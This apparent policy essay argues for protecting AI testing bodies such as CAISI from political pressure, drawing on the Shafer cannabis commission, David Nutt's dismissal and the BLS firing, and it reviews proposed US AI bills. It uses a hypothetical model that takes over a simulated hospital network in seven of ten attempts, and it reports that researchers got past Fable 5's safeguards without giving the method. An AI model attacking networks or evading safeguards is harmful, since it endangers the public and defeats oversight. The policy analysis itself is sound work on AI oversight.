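Instead of forbidding a dismissal, Congress could require the president to explain it. Such a rule would make a dismissal more embarrassing but wouldn't prevent it. The law already requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct in a federal agency. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without notice. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them, partly because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

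An evaluation body in the legislative branch would be safer. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. For a body inside the executive branch, Congress may do better to protect its procedures. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies must carry out their work. For example, a law could set the date for publishing test results, regardless of who is director.

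### David Nutt and the UK drugs council

Britain's best-known dismissal of a scientific adviser also involved cannabis. The adviser was David Nutt, a professor at Imperial College London who chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which by law advises the government on how strictly to classify drugs. The council had recommended keeping cannabis in Class C, the least serious class, but the government moved it up to Class B in January 2009. In February the government rejected the council's advice to move ecstasy down from Class A.

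That July, Nutt gave a lecture on measuring the harm that drugs do. He presented a ranking in which alcohol came fifth and tobacco ninth, ahead of cannabis, LSD and ecstasy. He also criticized the decision on cannabis and accused a former home secretary of distorting scientific research. A research center published the lecture in late October, and on October 30 Home Secretary Alan Johnson told Nutt to resign.

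Johnson wrote to Nutt that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy." He then denied in a letter to the *Guardian* that he had dismissed Nutt for his views, and objected that Nutt "cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy."

This is a better argument than Nutt's supporters usually admit. A minister needs to talk frankly with her advisers, which is hard if the chairman of her expert council may publicly attack her decision the next week. But Nutt's lecture contained findings as well as opinions about the law. The council existed to assess claims like his that alcohol did more harm than cannabis. The government's chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, said he agreed that cannabis was less harmful than alcohol and tobacco. Johnson could have answered the criticism of his policy and left Nutt in his post.

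Dismissing Nutt did not suppress the findings. Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks, and in early 2010 he founded an independent committee on drugs that continued to publish. He could do this because he had a university post and his evidence came from research that anyone could read. A tester dismissed from CAISI, however, would lose access to the unreleased models, and her successor would control the results.

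After David Nutt's dismissal, the British government published the *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* in March 2010. The principles promised advisers academic freedom and freedom from political interference, and let them speak to the press. The Ministerial Code, which sets standards of conduct for ministers, soon required ministers to have regard to the principles. But ministers kept the power to dismiss advisers. The principles also asked advisers and the government not to undermine "mutual trust," a phrase a minister could easily cite when dismissing another adviser like Nutt.

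The statute that set up the drugs council originally required it to include people with experience in named fields such as medicine, pharmacy and chemistry. Parliament removed that requirement in 2011, which gave ministers more freedom in choosing members.

### The jobs figures of August 2025

President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whom the Senate had confirmed in January 2024 by 86 votes to 8. Her case is closer to that of an AI evaluation body, because the bureau produces findings, including counts of American jobs, and does not campaign about policy.

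On August 1, 2025, the bureau reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Many employers reply late to the bureau's monthly survey, so it routinely revises its estimates, though these revisions were unusually large. Trump dismissed McEntarfer within hours and wrote, without offering evidence, that the numbers were "rigged" to make him and the Republicans look bad.

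William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, explained that the commissioner has almost no chance to rig the monthly figures, because career staff compile them and she sees them only when they are finished. He called the dismissal groundless. Fraud would have justified dismissing her, but a president who honestly suspected it could have asked the Labor Department's inspector general to investigate first.

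McEntarfer had a four-year term, but the statute includes the phrase "unless sooner removed" and requires no cause for removal. By itself, a fixed term mainly limits how long an official can serve and does not protect her from being removed earlier.

The bureau nevertheless continued to publish bad news after its deputy commissioner, a career official, took over. In September it reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June's figure to a loss of 13,000. A few days later it estimated that the economy had gained 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March 2025 than previously reported. The staff followed methods and a release schedule that they had already made public, so anyone who wanted to soften the figures would have had to break a visible rule.

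McEntarfer's dismissal may still have made the bureau's figures harder to trust, since a reader who sees a good number can now wonder whether somebody was afraid to publish a bad one. Trump first chose E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau, to replace her, but withdrew the nomination at the end of September. Congress did not change the rules on removing a commissioner in the months after the dismissal.

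AI testers cannot exactly copy the bureau's schedule of publishing on the first Friday of the month, because models are not released on a regular schedule. But if they announced the start of each test and published the report after a fixed delay, a missing report would be nearly as easy to notice, whoever was in charge.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Of the House bills on the testing center, the one furthest along would give the center a legal basis but its director little protection. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9363 on June 18, 2026. The U.S. Congress record lists four co-sponsors, including the Democrat Valerie Foushee. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week after its introduction, and the tracking site Modern Action still listed that vote as the latest action in early August. If the bill does not become law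 before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The main clauses are in the June 16 draft of the U.S. Congress's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). One way to judge them is to suppose the bill was already law when the evaluators finished the hypothetical hospital test.

The bill would secure the center's existence by requiring the secretary of commerce to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. An administration can now rename or dissolve the center by itself, and has already renamed it twice. Under the bill, an angry president would need Congress to abolish it. Transformer reasonably describes this as some insulation from politics.

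The draft bill would have done much less for the director. The secretary, acting through the under secretary in charge of NIST, appoints her without a Senate vote and must ensure that she has suitable experience. The draft sets no term and has no removal clause, so under the ordinary rule the secretary could dismiss her at will. On the day she reported the hospital finding, she would have had no more job security than Collin Burns had. The secretary must appoint the center's first director within three months of the bill's enactment, but the draft sets no deadline for filling later vacancies, so it would not have shortened the vacancy that followed Fall's resignation.

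The director could have published the finding. A clause headed "Optional publication" lets her release any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate." This is better than the present position because it gives the choice to her rather than the secretary, and she could point to the law if told not to publish. But the secretary could dismiss her and appoint a director who would decide against publication. The same draft requires the director to publish technical standards and guidelines, and it could have required her to publish evaluations too.

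She could also have bypassed the secretary. The draft entitles her to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send findings and recommendations directly to the White House science office and the National Security Council, which advises the president on security. This gives the center much of the influence that defenders of the autumn arrangement wanted, without placing it under White House management. Her access would be valuable if the Commerce Department were withholding a warning, but not if the White House wanted the warning kept quiet, as some of its officials reportedly did in June, because the draft gives her no similar right to write to Congress. The secretary sends the yearly report to two congressional committees. It must cover new AI capabilities that could affect national security, but it need not include individual test results.

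The developer might have been able to veto publication of the results. Any information that a company gives the director is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and she may not make it public without the company's consent. This rule is sensible for trade secrets, but the evaluators tested a model that the developer had supplied, so its lawyers could argue that the seven takeovers were information the center had only because of the company. The center would answer that its evaluators produced the result themselves. The draft does not settle the dispute, and a director with an impatient secretary might not want to go to court over it. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence stating that the center's own test results do not belong to the developer.

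The center would also have been short of money and people. The draft authorizes $20 million a year, twice the present appropriation but less than a quarter of UK AISI's funding. Congress would still have to pass a separate law each year to provide the money, and could provide less. The draft also lets the center hire no more than 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules on recruitment and pay.

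Obernolte himself called the funding "insufficient," according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift the limit on experts, then withdrew both. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the figure should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed. The obstacle was partly procedural, since House rules capped funding for this bill at $20 million, according to Transformer. Another withdrawn amendment dealt with repaying loans, presumably including the one from the modernization fund. None of the amendments on the committee's list concerned the director's tenure.

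Finally, the section would expire five years after it became law. (The drafters seem to have overlooked this when they authorized money through fiscal 2032. If the bill passed in December 2026, the center's legal basis would end less than three months into that fiscal year.) An expiry date helped protect the Shafer Commission because nobody expected Congress to renew it. CAISSI's staff would presumably want renewal, so they would have more reason to avoid offending the president and the leaders of Congress as the date approached. A director who got the hospital result in the fifth year would be under more pressure than in the first.

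The draft does improve the director's legal chances in one respect, by expressly denying her any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. *Slaughter* may still allow Congress to protect an office without those powers. The sponsors could therefore add a single seven-year term, dismissal only for cause, and a requirement that a secretary who removes a director give written reasons to both parties' committee leaders. A court might strike down the for-cause protection, so the bill should state that the other provisions would survive. It should also require publication on a fixed schedule, so that a new director would inherit both the hospital report and its due date.

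## Duties to answer a finding, and findings with legal force

A director with a secure post and a fixed publication date can get her report to the public, but she can't make the government act on it. The Shafer Commission delivered its cannabis report publicly and on time, and Nixon dismissed none of its members, but cannabis stayed in Schedule I.

### Why the schedule did not change

Roger Egeberg, the health official whom Congress consulted in 1970, advised keeping cannabis in Schedule I at least until ongoing studies were finished. But the Controlled Substances Act listed cannabis in Schedule I with no expiry date, and section 601, which created the commission, did not require anyone to review the schedule after the commission reported.

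The Attorney General could have rescheduled cannabis under section 201 of the act. He could begin on his own initiative, at the health secretary's request, or on a petition from any interested party. He then had to ask the health secretary for an evaluation, and the secretary's answers on scientific and medical matters were binding. If the secretary recommended leaving a drug uncontrolled, the Attorney General could not control it. The same act created the commission, but Congress gave the commission's findings no legal force.

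Even the department's findings had no effect until someone opened a case, and neither the Attorney General nor the health secretary opened one after the report arrived. The commission had also made inaction easier by not recommending that cannabis be moved to another schedule. Campaigners filed a petition that spring, which led to two decades of litigation.

A provisional measure tends to last when nobody has to decide to keep it. An Attorney General who moved cannabis to a lower schedule would have had to defend his reasons and take the blame if more teenagers smoked it, but he could leave it alone without defending anything. If each new Attorney General had a one in ten chance of reopening the matter, there would still be about a 35% chance that none of the first ten had done so, even if most of them would have chosen a lower schedule if they were classifying the drug for the first time.

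Placing cannabis in Schedule I also made it harder to reschedule. Moving it to Schedule II required evidence of an accepted medical use, but researchers who wanted to collect that evidence needed special federal approval and, for decades, could legally get the drug from only one American farm, at the University of Mississippi. Fifty years after the report, cannabis was still in Schedule I.

An expiry date would have required whoever wanted to keep the measure to act. Congress used one in 1984, when it let the Attorney General place new drugs in Schedule I in an emergency. The placement lasted a year, extendable by six months, and then lapsed unless he had completed the ordinary procedure. If the 1970 act had treated cannabis this way, Nixon's Attorney General would very likely have kept it in Schedule I. But he would have had to do so openly, with the commission's report available, and give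 reasons a court could review.

### Why leaders may reject expert advice

Someone who thinks Nixon was entitled to do nothing can argue as follows:

1. The people who decide public policy should answer to voters.
2. Elected leaders answer to voters, and appointed experts do not.
3. Policy depends on values as well as facts, and experts have no special authority on values.
4. Therefore elected leaders may reject experts' advice.

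Policymakers should generally answer to voters, although democracies leave some decisions to judges and central bankers. These exceptions are less serious than they look, because elected legislators created most of those posts and can change the rules that govern them. For the same reason, a law that attaches consequences to an evaluator's finding isn't undemocratic in itself. The legislature chooses the policy beforehand, and the evaluator reports whether the facts meet the law's conditions.

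Nixon answered to voters, and he carried 49 states in November 1972. But the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the report, because few people are likely to have chosen between him and George McGovern over cannabis. Congress, which was also elected, had asked for the report, while the power to reschedule cannabis lay with the Attorney General, an unelected official.

The point about values is the best part of the argument, and it justifies rejecting recommendations, because people elect presidents to make choices about values. The commission advised discouraging cannabis use partly because most adults disapproved of it, and Nixon could give that disapproval more weight. A president may likewise let a company release a model that is good at hacking because he thinks hospitals need it for their own defense.

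The argument does not justify denying a finding. If testers report that a model took over a simulated hospital network in seven of ten attempts, winning an election has no bearing on whether that result is accurate. Hiding the finding is even harder to defend on democratic grounds, because voters cannot hold leaders accountable for ignoring a result that was kept from them. If a president conceals the result and wins reelection, voters have not approved the decision to ignore it.

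The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments even in accepting a finding, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Ten attempts may be enough to warn hospitals but too few to justify taking a product worth billions off the market. A leader can therefore accept the seven takeovers and still ask for 50 more attempts before acting. This differs from denial because anyone can see what she accepts and what she does when the new results come in.

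So the democratic argument justifies letting a leader openly reject a recommendation or ask for stronger evidence. She could still do either under a law that required her to give reasons.

### A duty to answer

Nixon signed a law of this kind, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, on October 6, 1972, less than seven months after he rejected the cannabis report. When a presidential advisory committee submits a public report, the president or his delegate has a year to send Congress "either his proposals for action or his reasons for inaction" on its recommendations. The act came too late for the cannabis report, but it might have made little difference, because Nixon had already given a reason for inaction when he said that the law should not make a drug half legal.

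Compliance seems to have been poor. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that the agency overseeing advisory committees had not ensured that the replies to Congress were prepared. The act sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and courts are very reluctant to give a president orders. Presidents who create commissions have often delegated their other duties under the act to an agency head but kept the duty to report to Congress, so no official below the president is clearly at fault if the reply never comes.

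The act would do little for AI testing even if presidents obeyed it. It requires an answer only to recommendations, so a body that reported only what a model can do would not be entitled to an answer. It also excludes committees made up entirely of federal employees, so it would not cover CAISI's testers.

A better model is the duty to answer the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents. The secretary of transportation can refuse the board's recommendations, but must reply to each one separately, in writing, within 90 days. The secretary must say whether she will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give reasons for any refusal. The board publishes the correspondence and grades the replies, marking some "unacceptable." Because the board is permanent, it can also pursue a late reply, which the Shafer Commission could not have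 done with Nixon after it dissolved in 1973.

For AI, even a 90-day deadline is too long if the model goes on sale in 30. The deadline should fall before the release date whenever the evaluators finish in time. The law should also require the secretary to respond to findings by stating whether she accepts the test result and, if not, what was wrong with the test. Otherwise she could reply only that the department takes the matter seriously and is keeping it under review.

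A duty to answer takes some staff time and may produce a lot of dull letters. It gives a government only a weak reason to bring the evaluators under its influence, because an unwelcome finding requires no more than an awkward reply. That reason could still matter, since a minister who dislikes writing such replies may prefer a director who asks few questions.

### A duty to consult

Under Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the home secretary may not ask Parliament to reclassify a drug "except after consultation with or on the recommendation of the Advisory Council," a body of experts. Both houses must then approve the change. Consulting early helps because a minister who has not yet announced a policy can change her mind without embarrassment.

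The home secretary may ignore the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs after consulting it. The government did so over cannabis in the dispute that preceded David Nutt's dismissal. It did so again in 2023, when the council advised against controlling nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, under the Misuse of Drugs Act and ministers made it a Class C drug that November. The consultation still had some value, because members of Parliament could read the advice before they voted.

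The duty to consult also gave the council some leverage. In March 2010, the council's veterinary member resigned while ministers were preparing to ban the stimulant mephedrone. The statute then required the council to include someone from that field, so her departure raised doubts about whether ministers could lawfully consult it. They went ahead with the ban, and Parliament removed the list of required fields the following year. A duty to consult does little to constrain ministers if they can also choose whom they have to consult.

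A more serious weakness is that the duty applies only when a minister wants to change a drug's classification. The council may volunteer advice at any time, but the act does not require the minister to reply, and she can leave a classification unchanged without consulting anyone. A law like this would have been useless against Nixon, who wanted to keep cannabis's classification as it was. It would also do little about a dangerous AI model that a private company is about to release, because the government can allow the release by doing nothing. It is better suited to decisions that require the government to act, such as restricting a model or buying one for public hospitals.

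Consultation takes time, which is a problem in an emergency. In 2011 Parliament gave ministers a faster option for new drugs, a temporary ban lasting up to a year. A minister who must consult also has a reason to want friendly advisers, or to ask them a convenient question. For example, she might ask whether an AI model will help an attacker while its safeguards are working, when the worry is that someone will get past them.

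### Automatic effect

A finding has automatic effect when the law requires a consequence to follow from it unless someone with authority stops it. A government that dislikes the consequence then has to override it, which is much harder to do quietly than ignoring a report.

The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from treating a food additive as safe if tests showed that it caused cancer in people or animals. In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumors in rats fed large doses of saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and the FDA moved to ban it. The public objected loudly, and that November Congress required a warning label instead and suspended the ban for 18 months, a suspension it kept renewing. Scientists later concluded that the tumors came from a process in rats that does not occur in people, and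 Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

The override turned out to be right. It was also public, everyone knew who was responsible for it, and the label told shoppers about the finding in the meantime. But the case shows the main drawback of giving findings automatic legal effect. The clause made no allowance for dose or for differences between rats and people, so an accurate finding led toward a bad result.

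AI tests will also raise false alarms. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, two of which are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others. On average it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 harmless ones, so half of the holds will fall on harmless models. That is a good reason to keep holds short and give developers a quick way to challenge them, but a weaker reason to have no holds, because without them developers would release nearly two dangerous models a year that the test had flagged.

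Automatic effect also depends on having enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that a requirement in an OpenAI blueprint, which would tie a model's release to its evaluation, would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity." The center would therefore need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Suppose five companies each release four models a year and the center can test one a month. If the law allows the release of untested models, eight of the year's 20 will be released without testing. If the law holds them back, the queue will be eight months long by the end of the first year, and the center will be under heavy pressure to test less thoroughly.

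Legal force gives both developers and the government much more reason to capture an evaluator. If a model would earn its developer $10 million a day, a 90-day hold would cost $900 million. Cutting the chance of a hold from 20% to 10% would be worth $90 million to the developer, or nine times CAISSI's annual appropriation. If the government only had to answer the finding, and the bad publicity would cost the developer $20 million in sales, the same reduction would be worth $2 million. CAISSI's officials already report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), although their findings have no legal force. An administration that had promoted a model would care far more about that arrangement if a bad result could stop the release.

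Letting an evaluator block a product also raises a constitutional problem. She would probably be exercising executive power, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress may be unable to protect her from dismissal. The law could instead have evaluators issue only the finding, and require the commerce secretary either to impose a hold or to publish signed reasons for refusing. The secretary, whom the president can dismiss anyway, would then hold the formal power. This might not satisfy the Supreme Court, which treated the medical experts in *Braidwood* as officers. But their ratings took effect unless the health secretary intervened, whereas a hold would take effect only if the commerce secretary ordered it.

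### How Mythos and Fable went offline

CAISI's findings had no legal force in June 2026, when the government restricted two of the most capable American models. On June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Sy and Hudgins report in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that President Trump agreed this was a security risk, and that his team abruptly placed export restrictions on Anthropic. The company said it could comply only by cutting off every user of Fable 5 and of the more advanced Mythos 5.

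The government released few details of the researchers' findings. Anthropic argued that other models, including some that anyone could download, could do the same things. Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the dispute for the *Wall Street Journal*, told Sy that many security experts who had seen the research agreed with Anthropic and thought the government had overreacted. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter complaining that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

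Testers were the right people to judge whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere, and CAISI had apparently examined the model only days before. Yet Transformer described CAISI as "only peripherally involved" in this decision and in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. When the White House first responded to Mythos, the officials weighing in reportedly included the Treasury and commerce secretaries, the national cyber director and several presidential aides.

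Transformer's explanation is that nobody in the government or the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the center. That is true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because UK AISI also lacks regulatory powers and appears to have more influence. Personal access and money also matter, and a legal duty to listen is most useful to an office that has neither.

Unlike in 1972, the government may have erred here by restricting too much. A duty to answer CAISI's report would not have helped much, since there was no public report. A duty to consult CAISI would have helped more. CAISI already had results, so it could probably have told the commerce secretary over a weekend how Fable 5 compared with available models. If she thought the danger too urgent to wait, the law could have let her act at once and consult within three days.

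The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, so outsiders could not tell how much the restriction was due to the safeguards and how much to that dispute. If the government had published a standard in advance, it could also have shown whether Fable 5 failed it, and it would have had to apply the same standard to Anthropic's rivals.

### What three bills would do with an evaluation

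Members of Congress have since proposed giving evaluations more weight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and what happens if officials do nothing.

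| Proposal | Who tests | If officials do nothing | What officials can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Private verification organizations | The developer can release the model | Suspend or restrict the model |
| MONITOR | Private verification organizations | The developer cannot release the model | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | The developer must still meet federal safety standards | Block the release |

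The FRONTIER Act would change least. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original version on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would have required large developers to publish a plan for managing risks and undergo a yearly audit of whether they followed it. According to BillTrack50's summary, licensed private organizations would also have assessed whether very large developers' plans were good enough.

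A bad assessment would not have stopped a release by itself, because the finding that counted was the commerce secretary's, not the evaluators'. The secretary could suspend or restrict a model after making a written finding that it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk," according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That power required her to give written reasons for acting, but not for leaving a model alone. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, by contrast, calls for reasons when the government does not act, as happened with cannabis.

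The threshold was also high, because the bill defined an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A secretary could accept that a model had taken over a simulated hospital network in seven of ten attempts and still say that no catastrophe was impending, since nobody had yet attacked a real one.

The July bill did have two useful safeguards. First, its emergency orders expired. PolicyRisk explains that provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days and that final ones generally lasted up to 90 days unless the secretary renewed them. A restriction could still have lasted for years, but the secretary would have had to renew it about four times a year, which nobody ever had to do for cannabis. Second, the bill required Congress's auditor to report annually on whether the private evaluators were independent of the AI industry. These reports would give Congress a regular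 chance to notice capture, though they would not prevent it.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. It is the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Without a standard to apply, an evaluator can report what a model did but not that it failed.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The bill comes closest to giving findings automatic effect, because a model would stay unreleased if an official ignored a bad evaluation. This reversed default is the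 bill's main strength, and it addresses the problem that kept cannabis in Schedule I better than a duty to answer findings by letter would.

The problems described above are most severe under licensing. A shortage of evaluators would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. Each private evaluator's report could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the company it concerned, so a licensing law should keep developers from choosing their own evaluators. An official could also approve a model against the evaluators' advice, and the law should require her to publish her reasons when she does.

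The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three proposals and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors, Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The outline includes civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose what Jacobs called "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

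Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The testing center could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

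Testing models before internal use is an advance, since a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it. Because the government would set the standards beforehand, a finding that a model failed to meet them would have consequences.

Evaluators placed inside companies would see far more than visitors do, but after years of sharing a building with a company's engineers, they may start to think like them. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long each of its resident inspectors can stay at one American power plant. The draft would also turn the center into a regulator, which would give others more reason to control its director and make the director easier for a president to remove.

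Hashim and colleagues see the delay as the draft's biggest problem. The secretary would get her emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would be December 2028 if the bill became law in June 2027. Until then, the government would be roughly where it was in June 2026, able to shut down a model in an afternoon but without a standard for judging it.

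Outside audits may arrive much sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. An audit can change little if the company and the government are both free to ignore it.

The sponsors of all three bills could address part of this immediately. Safety standards take time to write, and the center would have to recruit evaluators before placing them in companies. A duty to consult the center before restricting a model, and to answer its findings within two weeks, does not depend on the standards or the evaluators, so it could take effect the day the law was signed.

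## What an evaluation body should do when its findings are unwelcome

Nixon rejected the Shafer Commission's cannabis report and did nothing with it, but other people used it for years. Between 1973 and 1978, eleven states with about a third of the country's population ended jail terms for possessing small amounts of cannabis. The report came before all eleven laws, but that is weak evidence that it caused them, because the other 39 states had the same report and did not pass such laws.

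### Oregon and the states that followed

Oregon acted first, in the summer of 1973. In *High in America*, a history of NORML, Anderson traces the law to Stephen Kafoury, a Portland teacher who ran for the legislature in 1972. While canvassing, Kafoury smelled cannabis at several doors and promised the people inside to do something about the law. He already had allies, including a district attorney who had stopped prosecuting possession and the Portland City Club, which had called for reform. Governor Tom McCall had argued for reform as a witness before the Shafer Commission, so Oregon also had some influence on the commission.

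Kafoury's first bill would have removed criminal penalties for privately possessing up to eight ounces and for growing two plants. The legislature defeated it, then within days passed a more limited bill that set a fine of up to $100 for possessing up to an ounce. The defeated bill was closer to the commission's advice on private possession, but the newspaper article *Oregon Adapts to Mild Marijuana Law* (1974) described Oregon as the only state to have adopted the commission's proposal.

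NORML had no part in passing the Oregon law but quickly saw a use for it. Its witnesses told other legislatures that the commission had provided the blueprint and Oregon had led the way. At first this did not work. The Massachusetts senate voted down a similar bill by 26 to 13 a few weeks later, and bills failed in six other states that year.

Five states passed decriminalization laws in 1975. Anderson attributes this mainly to Nixon's resignation in August 1974 and the elections that followed, which brought many young Democrats into state legislatures. In California, Governor Ronald Reagan had vetoed earlier bills, but his successor signed one that had passed the assembly with one vote to spare. Possession arrests in the state fell from about 88,000 in 1975 to about 10,000 in 1976, and police issued about 40,000 citations instead.

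DiChiara and Galliher give the report more credit in *Dissonance and Contradictions in the Origins of Marihuana Decriminalization*, their 1994 study of all eleven states. They call it "the key triggering event" and say the states modeled their laws closely on it. But much of their evidence suggests other causes, since the legislators, prosecutors and judges they quote talk mostly about crowded prisons, wasted police time and young people from respectable families going to jail.

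The laws are mixed evidence that the states borrowed from the commission. Seven of the eleven set the limit at one ounce, as the commission had for possession in public, but an ounce was also the amount people usually bought. In California, the sponsor had asked for three ounces but accepted one to win over a former undersheriff. The penalties match the commission's advice less well. Its majority wanted private possession to be no offense, while the states set fines, and five of them still classed possession as some kind of misdemeanor. Most of these laws look more like the civil fine that Representatives Rogers and Carter had proposed in their reservation to the report.

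Alaska is the clearest case of direct use of the commission's report. In May 1975 the state's supreme court ruled that the right to privacy in the Alaska constitution protected possessing cannabis at home for personal use. The court listed the report among the works it had examined. J. Thomas Ungerleider, one of Nixon's appointees to the commission, had testified in the case, and NORML paid his expenses.

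HeinOnline's *How the Carter Administration Almost Decriminalized Marijuana* (2025) says that states acted on the commission's recommendation. Stroup (2020), NORML's founder, goes further in *A Founder Looks at 50*, calling the report perhaps the most important single step in modern cannabis policy, though he has campaigned with it for fifty years. A more cautious reading is that the report made it safer for politicians to support a change they already had local reasons to want.

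### Carter asks Congress to act

In his *Drug Abuse Message to the Congress* of August 2, 1977, President Jimmy Carter credited the commission by name, cited its conclusion and wrote that it was "time to implement those basic recommendations" (Carter, 1977). He asked Congress to replace federal criminal penalties for possessing up to an ounce of cannabis with a fine. Stroup, a campaigner, says he helped draft the statement, so some of the wording may be his.

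Carter also had evidence that the commission lacked in 1972. He wrote that states such as Oregon and California had noted no significant increase in cannabis smoking after they removed criminal penalties. This evidence was only suggestive, because the laws were new and use was rising nationally. Carter wrote that more than 45 million Americans had tried cannabis, compared with the commission's figure of 24 million. Congress never passed his proposal. Peter Bourne, the adviser who had testified for the administration that March, resigned in 1978 in a scandal over a prescription.

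### The petition and the treaty

On May 18, 1972, NORML and other groups petitioned the government to remove cannabis from control or move it to Schedule V, the least strict class. Leventhal (1974) wrote in the appeals court's opinion in the resulting case, *National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws v. Ingersoll*, that the petition relied on the commission's report "in good measure." On the science, however, the petitioners in some respects preferred the technical volume, which they called "the more objective Appendix." Leventhal also noted that the House committee behind the 1970 act had expected the commission's recommendations to help decide how cannabis should be classified.

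The official in charge, John Ingersoll, refused to accept the petition for filing. He argued that the Single Convention, a 1961 drug treaty, ruled out what the petition asked for. A Justice Department opinion held that the Attorney General could reject the petition on that ground without the usual referral to health officials. So nobody in the government had to say whether the commission's evidence was right. A court sent the case back in 1974 and ruled against the government again in 1977. In 1988 an administrative law judge recommended Schedule II, but the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) refused, and a court upheld the refusal in 1994.

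The government later used the same treaty to loosen controls on cannabis. On April 23, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche had moved cannabis medicines approved by the Food and Drug Administration and state-licensed medical cannabis to Schedule III under his power to carry out the treaty. By late October, the Drug Enforcement Administration had started approving sellers, according to *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries* (Zimmermann, 2026). A month later, a court blocked some of the agency's restrictions on medical cannabis, according to *Court blocks DEA medical cannabis restrictions* (Angell, 2026).

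Other cannabis was still in Schedule I. A hearing on moving it to Schedule III opened on June 29, and DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* lists transcripts for eleven days of testimony. The agency had filed its final brief by November 9, according to *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing* (Angell, 2026).

The Shafer Commission deserves little credit for any of this. The Justice Department cited an executive order by President Trump and the states' long record of regulating medical cannabis as its grounds, and the commission had not recommended a different schedule.

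### What the members and staff did next

After Nixon rejected its advice, the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse reaffirmed all its cannabis recommendations in its second report, *Drug Use in America*, a year later. *Drug Use in America* also advised the United States to get cannabis removed from the Single Convention, because the drug did not pose the same problems as opiates and coca products. If the government had done so, it would have lost its main reason for refusing the petition.

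The second report also asked Congress to set up another commission four years later to judge what had worked. That was sensible, since the original commission would no longer exist. When Senator James Eastland opened hearings in 1974 with witnesses who stressed the dangers of cannabis, no commission remained to answer them. Members and staff could speak only as individuals, as Ungerleider did in Alaska and Senator Javits did by sponsoring decriminalization bills. Richard Bonnie was still calling for a successor commission about twenty years later in *America's Drug Policy*.

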